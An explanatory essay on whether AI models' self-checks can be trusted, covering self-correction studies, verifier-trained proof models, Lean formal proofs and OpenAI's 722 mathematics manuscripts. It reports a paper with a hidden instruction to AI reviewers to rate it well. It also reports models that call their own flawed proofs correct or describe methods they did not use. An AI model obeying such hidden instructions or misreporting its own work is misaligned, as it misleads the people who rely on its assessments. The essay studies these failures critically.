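Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, and its self-check passes 95% of the right ones. If it also passes 80% of the wrong ones, an answer that passes has about a 73% chance of being right, so the user has learned almost nothing. If it passes only 10% of the wrong ones, the chance is about 96%. In terms of odds,

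odds after a pass = odds before × (share of right answers passed / share of wrong answers passed)

The fraction is about 1.2 for the first check and 9.5 for the second.

Repeating the check helps only if the repeats fail independently. Suppose the weaker check has a one in five chance of catching any error each time it runs. An answer that passes ten times in a row is then 93% likely to be right, though the ten checks also reject two fifths of the right answers. But if the check catches the same fifth of the errors every time, ten passes are no better evidence than one that an answer is right.

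### Early attempts at self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again in the light of the review, for up to two rounds. Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure. Huang and colleagues got similar gains when they did what those studies had done, which was to use the correct answers to decide when to stop. When the models had to decide for themselves whether to keep an answer, the gains disappeared:

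| | First answer | Reviewed, stopping once right | Reviewed without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

If the experimenter stops asking for reviews as soon as the answer is right, the model can't change a right answer to a wrong one, so even guessing raises the score. On the common-sense questions, which have five options, a model that picked at random among the options it hadn't tried would have gone from 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds, close to what GPT-3.5 achieved.

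Without outside help, GPT-3.5 changed right answers in mathematics to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. The wording of the request also mattered. Llama-2's accuracy in mathematics fell from 62% to 43.5% after one round in which the researchers asked it to report any serious problems, but only to 58% when they asked it to verify the answer and explain. A request to look for problems may work like an objection without evidence, which a model should resist when its answer is right.

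Huang and colleagues also tested a method in which three copies of ChatGPT criticise each other's answers. After nine responses, this method got 83.0% of the mathematics problems right, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But taking the most common of nine separate answers got 88.2%. Voting like this corrects mistakes that a model makes only occasionally, but not those it makes most of the time.

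### What reasoning models changed

The models in that study are now very old, and the most advanced models today do much of their checking in a reasoning trace before the user sees an answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, so a trace in which the model corrects its own mistake can receive the full reward. Ordinary text contains fewer such corrections, since people usually publish only the corrected version.

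Models may be able to find errors that they don't normally look for. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) studied the "self-correction blind spot", in which a model corrects an error from a user but leaves the identical error in its own output. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), the blind-spot rate averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models, and appending "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%, which would leave about 7%.

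Because the error is the same in both places, its difficulty can't explain the difference. The model may favour its own text, or it may be more used to replying to a user's message than to interrupting its own. The effect of "Wait" suggests that the models could often have checked but didn't start. But the word may also hint that something is wrong. To judge how useful such a check is, we would also need to know how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a right answer.

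A model can also respond to a failed check by giving no answer. One of OpenAI's models did this with the sixth problem of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Scientific American interviewed two of the researchers, Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu, about why this was a major step towards preventing made-up answers. The result is encouraging, but we can't tell from one unanswered problem how often the model would accept a wrong proof.

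Rewarding a model for right final answers doesn't ensure that its reasoning is sound, because it can reach the right number by a bad argument. The method is also hard to apply to proofs, which often have no final number to compare with an answer key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), who try to overcome these limits in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models trained this way often declare flawed proofs valid, even when the flaws are obvious.

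### A model trained to grade its own proofs

Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek had mathematicians score proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. They then trained a model, the verifier, to list a proof's faults and predict its score. Since the verifier could predict a low score correctly while inventing the faults, they trained another model to check whether the faults were real.

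They then trained a proof-writing model, using the verifier's scores as the reward. When they asked this model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. So they added a reward for honest grading:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |self-grade − proof score|) × quality of the self-assessment

The proof score comes from the verifier. If the model writes a worthless proof and gives it full marks, it receives no reward. If it gives the proof 0 and explains the faults well, it receives 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment receives 1, so the model gains by admitting failure but gains more by fixing the proof.

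This reward doesn't teach the model to express degrees of confidence. If a model estimates a 60% chance that its proof is perfect and a 40% chance that it is worthless, its expected reward is highest when it gives itself a 1, assuming the quality of its assessment is the same either way. A self-grade of 1 may therefore mean only that the model estimates the proof is more likely to be perfect than not.

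Shao and colleagues compared the model's self-grades with the verifier's on 31 problems from the 2024 Olympiad shortlist. The model made 32 separate attempts at each problem and revised each attempt up to seven times, stopping if it gave itself full marks. For each problem, the researchers picked the proof with the highest self-grade. The verifier scored these proofs significantly higher than the average attempt, so the self-grades helped distinguish better proofs from worse.

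However, the verifier was not very independent of the proof-writing model, which began as a copy of it and was then rewarded for agreeing with it. If the two shared a misconception, both would pass the same bad proof.

Human experts provide better evidence. On 24 problems from three competitions, the model refined its proofs until one passed all 64 of its own checks or it reached the limit of 16 rounds. Experts marked the best proofs and judged that the model had fully solved 20 of the problems, including five of the six from the 2025 Olympiad. All 20 solutions had passed every check. On the problems it hadn't fully solved, the model typically found the real faults in its own proofs.

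This suggests that a trained self-check can be very informative, at least on competition problems. The model checked these proofs without outside help, but it had learned what counts as a good proof partly from the mathematicians' scores.

### Running code, looking things up and asking another model

Suppose a model claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. A program can test this without relying on whatever led the model to the claim. It will find a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 the result is 1,681, or 41 × 41. One such case is enough to refute a general claim, but a program that stopped at n = 39 would have seemed to confirm this one.

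Looking up sources can expose a different kind of mistake. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, corrected him. On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that others had already published. Checking the proofs would not have revealed the error, because the false claim was that the problems were unsolved.

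A user can also ask another model to check an answer, but that model may have learned the same falsehoods from similar training text. The text under review can also contain instructions that sway the second model. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that a publisher retracted a paper that had an instruction to AI reviewers to give it a good review. The instruction was hidden in one of the paper's figures, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph.

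A harsh verdict from another model is not informative by itself either. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol labelled one of the high-profile results from another OpenAI model "a serious hallucination". We would need to know how often GPT-5.6 Sol applies that label to correct proofs to judge how much this should lower our trust in the result.

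### Formal proof and the 722 manuscripts

Mathematics has a much stricter check. An author can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then tests whether every step follows from the ones before it. The program doesn't use the model's assessment of the proof, so a proof with an invalid step fails even if the model has labelled it correct.

Such strictness is especially valuable when most attempts fail. The better self-check at the start of this section passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. There, passing the check raised an answer's chance of being right from 70% to 96%, but for a model that solves only 10% of problems, it would raise that chance only to 51%. To reach 99%, the check would have to pass no more than about one wrong proof in a thousand.

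On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they belong to 372 families of related results and came from a test in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI says the model failed to solve thousands of the problems. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

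OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. It is therefore unclear whether this case shows the value of checking one's own work or of having others check it.

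By late November, news reports mentioned more manuscripts with corrections to flaws that had invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that lack a Lean proof.

Checking those by hand is slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found only one with a formal proof. OpenAI had already misjudged its own work in February, when it published attempts at ten research problems in the First Proof challenge. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI considered at least five attempts likely to be correct, but that another, which it had been confident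 about, turned out to be wrong.

### What a proof checker leaves open

Lean can verify that a formal statement follows from its axioms and definitions, but not that the statement means what the author's sentence meant. For example, Lean's basic subtraction for natural numbers (the whole numbers from 0 upwards) stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. A model could therefore prove in Lean that (x − y) + y is not always equal to x, since (2 − 3) + 3 is 3. The proof would be valid, but if the model then claimed in English to have refuted a rule of school algebra, it would be wrong, because "minus" in the English sentence doesn't mean Lean's operation.

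This kind of mismatch can arise in many more places in research mathematics, because a theorem may depend on dozens of definitions. A proof can also rely on extra axioms added by its author. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes, such certificates leave some of the work to a human reader. She has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the sentence, though she doesn't have to read the whole proof. It helps to try the definitions on easy cases, such as checking that a definition of "prime" excludes 1.

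If the same model writes both the sentence and its formal version, it may misunderstand the problem the same way both times. It would be safer for someone else to write a formal version before seeing the model's. Any difference between the two formal versions would then point to a possible misunderstanding.

The formal proof may also differ from the written one. In September 2026, OpenAI published a paper with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen, of the University of Cambridge, found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

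If he is right, the theorem is secure, but mathematicians who study the paper are reading an argument that Lean hasn't checked. Similarly, when the model added 36 and 59, its explanation supported the right total but described a method it hadn't used.

A formal proof also doesn't establish that a result is new. Scientific American reports that a key step in a result from OpenAI's Astra model combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Mathematicians had to know the literature to find this out.

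### Claims without an outside check

Some claims can be checked, but not by most people. In late October, OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Other mathematicians can't check the proof until it is released.

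For other claims, the evidence is missing. If a model states what Peano said to a friend on an unrecorded walk, there is nothing to look up. A forecast can eventually be checked, but not by the time the user has to decide whether to act on it.

Other claims call for judgement, such as that a summary is fair or that an explanation is clear. The 722 manuscripts raised this problem too. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt, of New York University, dismissed some of them as AI rubbish, while another mathematician, Hector Pasten, thought the ones he had seen were better at citing other people's work. Lean can check a proof in a badly written paper, but not whether a reader will understand it. A model might be trained to predict experts' opinions well, but where the experts disagree, there is no agreed score to train it on.

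A model's claims about its own sentences are even harder to check. If a model says that by "kiwi" it meant the bird, a user can't check this by running a program or consulting a book, and most users of commercial chatbots can't see the model's hidden states. If the user asks the model to check its explanation, the model will reread the same conversation and may well approve the explanation even if it was only a good guess.
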